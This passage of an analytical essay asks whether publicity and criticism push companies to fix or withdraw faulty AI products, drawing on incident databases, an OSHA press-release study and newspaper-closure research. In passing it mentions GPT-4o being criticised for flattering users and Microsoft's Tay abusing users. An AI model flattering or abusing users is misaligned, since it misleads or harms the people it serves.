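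The visibility of criticism mattered too. Zoom users with darker skin had noticed that the company's virtual backgrounds worked badly for them, and some posted about it. Zoom responded only after one post went viral, when it invited the post's author to a private call. The call convinced him that the company was serious, but the public didn't learn what it had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who handled criticism privately were less likely to repair or withdraw the product.

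Courts could force unwilling owners to stop, but usually took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home care spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

These patterns suggest that pressure should work better on a consumer chatbot than on the same model used in a welfare office. But they come from comparing a few dozen well-known cases. Johnson and colleagues also relied on public documents, and they suspect that owners sometimes had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts.

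### Ninety-one abandoned systems

For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched all 2,109 entries in AIAAIC, the repository that Xiao and colleagues had also used, instead of starting from selected stories. In October 2025 they looked for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal" in the column that records how those responsible had responded. They found 143 entries, of which 91, or 4.3% of the repository, were cases where someone had actually abandoned an AI system. In 77 of those 91 cases (85%), the system was already in use.

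They then coded the reasons for each decision. Feedback from outsiders or staff, including social media backlash, criticism by advocacy groups and investigative reporting, contributed to the decision in about half the cases. They give the number as 48 in their text and 45 in a table, and several other counts differ.

To learn about projects that never reached the news, researchers surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and another five that the respondents thought their employers should have abandoned.

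| Reason | 91 cases from the repository | 17 cases from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, staff, advocates or the press | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| The organisation's own priorities | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 9 |

Ethical concerns contributed to 89% of the public cases but only 18% of those in the survey, where technical trouble was the most common reason. The survey had only 17 cases, all from volunteers, but someone who knew only the public cases would probably greatly overestimate how often ethics, and perhaps criticism, ends an AI project.

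An organization that changes course after public criticism may also have other reasons. When Stanford University took down its language model Alpaca, critics had pointed out that it spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson also mentioned the cost of keeping it running. The same may be true of OpenAI's adult mode.

The 4.3% doesn't measure how often pressure works either, because many of the other 2,018 entries describe an organisation that nobody had asked to abandon anything. Chappidi and Singh also left out systems that came back or that the owner only changed. They therefore excluded HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, even though it had removed facial analysis from its product. A critic of the facial analysis would count that removal as a success.

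### Who responds to an incident

Getting a response should be easier when it is clear who is responsible for an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for this pattern in another collection, the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them in March 2025. Since 2023 its editors have marked reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found 163 such reports, covering 48 incidents, or 5% of all incidents in the database.

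Even that overstates how often companies answered. The researchers read the 163 reports and found that only five were official responses from a developer or deployer. The others quoted a spokesperson who had replied to a journalist, or described what victims, schools, the police or lawmakers had done. In the five official responses, the companies said they intended to learn but explained almost nothing about what they would do differently.

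The same known organisation had built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with a marked response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a marked response. These shares work out to a response rate of about 4% for incidents with one known organisation, compared with about 15% for those where neither was known.

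Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable culprit does not necessarily lead to more accountability. Their numbers support a weaker claim, that a known and powerful company can often say nothing. When nobody knows who built or used a system, the marked responses must come from someone other than that person or company. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, and the 21 marked responses record the actions of parents, the school, the police and legislators. The comparison is therefore between formal answers from companies, which are rare, and public outcry, which is common.

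The database contains some evidence that companies respond better when their products harm organisations than when they harm users. In seven incidents, users were the victims, a single known organisation was responsible, and there was a response. In three of these, officials held the organisation to account, partly under existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the organisation mostly did something minor, such as acknowledging the problem or temporarily disabling a feature. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users, but it opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call the evidence for this difference tentative, and it rests on only a handful of incidents.

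### Why these figures cannot give a success rate

Both databases depend on news reports, mostly in English, and on the work of a few volunteers. One prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database described searching for articles about an incident until the articles stopped being interesting or time ran out. The databases therefore contain few faults that companies fixed after a private email, and few that harmed people reporters overlooked.

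An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose AI products have 1,000 serious faults in a year. Companies willingly fix 600 as soon as someone inside complains, and reporters never hear about them. Companies resist fixing the other 400. Journalists expose 100 of these, and companies then fix 40 of those. Of the 300 that journalists don't expose, companies eventually fix 30 for their own reasons.

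The right way to measure the effect of publicity is to compare the 100 faults that journalists exposed with the 300 similar ones that they didn't. Companies fixed 40 of the 100 exposed faults, but they would have fixed about 10 of those anyway, so publicity was responsible for only about 30 fixes. A researcher who had only news reports might credit publicity with all 40. Another, with access to the companies' own records, would find that they had fixed 70% of the faults that nobody publicised (630 of 900), compared with 40% of the publicised ones, and might wrongly conclude that publicity makes a fix less likely.

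Legal and public pressure also tend to come at the same time. Two weeks after the Associated Press reported on a tool that Oregon used to predict child maltreatment, the state's human services department decided to stop a pilot that had run for four years. But Senator Ron Wyden had asked the department about racial bias immediately after the article. The department may have reacted to the article or to Wyden, who might never have asked without the article.

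Testers could measure the effect of publicity directly by finding 80 minor faults in AI products, reporting all of them privately to the companies, and choosing 40 at random to publish at once. They would test every product again after 60 days and then publish the rest. If companies had fixed 20 of the publicised faults and eight of the others, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in a hundred. With half as many faults and the same fix rates, it would do so almost one time in ten. Testers could not ethically delay publishing a dangerous fault, so the experiment would reveal little about the most serious cases. Companies might also fix the private faults because they expected them to be published next, which would make publicity look less effective than it is.

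### Safety violations and local newspapers

Researchers have found something close to this experiment in other industries. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 its regional offices adopted a common rule for publicising the worst offenders. If an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off ($40,000 in most regions, $45,000 in the others), the office sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press.

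OSHA issued press releases about penalties above a cut-off of about $40,000. A factory with a $41,000 penalty was probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, and employers could not aim to stay just below the cut-off because OSHA had not announced it publicly. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) used the cut-off to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the penalty, looking mainly at other workplaces nearby. After a press release, those within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, a bigger improvement than if OSHA had inspected each of them, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). They also had fewer injuries.

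Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In an earlier draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) estimated 40 or more, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The improvement happened only where labour unions were strong, but there it happened even in workplaces without a union. This suggests that managers worried about what workers would do with the information. If they had feared only an inspection, they should have reacted the same way everywhere.

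The influence of the press can also be measured by what happens when newspapers close. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examined 33 closures of daily newspapers in the United States, comparing factories, shops and offices in the affected counties with others in the same state. Over the next three years, violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, so it seems that violations mainly became more serious.

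The increase in violations appeared mainly at large, much-reported companies and in counties that had only one newspaper. A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to cut corners, but it should have affected less prominent companies too. The researchers got a similar result when they looked only at closures they could attribute to Craigslist, the website that took away newspapers' classified advertising. They could count only violations that the authorities detected, and newspapers may help to detect them, so the real increase was probably larger.

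Li, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *When Spotlights Fade*, found the same pattern among individuals. They followed almost 950,000 American financial advisers through 247 newspaper closures. After a closure, advisers in the county were 19% more likely than average to commit misconduct, and less likely to lose their jobs for it. Newspapers seem to deter misconduct partly because employers are quicker to dismiss an adviser whose clients have read about the case.

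However, Heese and colleagues cite earlier research in which critical coverage did not lead companies to change executive pay. Excessive pay is usually legal, while the OSHA and newspaper studies mostly concern conduct that breaks a rule.

### What carries over to AI companies

The most important lesson from OSHA is that publicity about one company can change others. If that is also true of AI, studies that count only the responses of criticised companies miss part of the benefit. But the few observations available are discouraging. Amazon and Kairos still had large gaps six months after the New York Times named their competitors, and Meta launched Muse Image six months after the scandal over Grok.

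The finding about unions may carry over too, in the more general form that information changes a company's behavior when someone can use it to penalize the company. At an AI company, that could be skilled staff, a business partner, paying customers or a regulator. This would help explain why similar criticism changed OpenAI's behavior but not Google's.

The size of these effects does not apply to AI products. OSHA publicised violations of written rules after an official inspection, and the remedy was often as simple as a guardrail. Critics of AI products often have no rule to point to and disagree about the remedy. For example, some wanted GPT-4o withdrawn because it flattered users, while others wanted it back. Engineers may also not know how to remove a fault from a model without causing another.

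The newspaper studies measured the effects of losing routine coverage. The biggest AI companies get plenty of it, so one more critical article may add little. The studies may apply better to the thousands of small companies that build products on someone else's model. No reporter regularly covers a maker of talking teddy bears, so losing one consumer group that tests toys could matter a great deal.

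### Conditions that favour change

In the table, "well supported" means several large studies with a credible comparison group agree. "Suggestive" means the evidence fits the claim but comes from a single study or has other plausible explanations. "Conjecture" means the only evidence is a few anecdotes or an analogy.

| Condition | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters or officials publicise breaches of existing rules | Well supported in other industries, conjecture for AI | The OSHA and newspaper studies, none of which covers AI products |
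| Critics name companies and publish a test that anyone can repeat | Suggestive | Three named face-analysis companies improved, as did Amazon after its turn, but nobody had earlier figures for the companies left out |
| The fault is the one that critics tested | Suggestive | Microsoft and Amazon closed one gap and had large ones on other tasks |
| The product is for consumers, stands alone and is easy to withdraw | Suggestive | Patterns in 40 selected campaigns, and Muse Image |
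| An official with power over the company takes up the criticism | Suggestive | Oregon's pilot, and three of the seven incidents in which users were harmed and a response existed |
| Somebody the company depends on can impose a cost | Suggestive for workplace safety, conjecture for AI | OSHA's press releases worked only where unions were strong |
| The victim is an organisation and not an ordinary user | Conjecture | Microsoft's different responses to two incidents |
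| Rivals learn from a company's embarrassment | Suggestive for workplace safety, conjecture for AI | OSHA's effect on neighbouring workplaces, against the examples of Amazon, Kairos and Muse Image |

The second condition is the easiest for critics to create. They can't give a company a strong union or make its product easy to withdraw, but they can publish a test, keep some of its questions private and run it again six months later. They should include competitors from the start, because the best study in the field is only suggestive, mainly because it lacks 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos.
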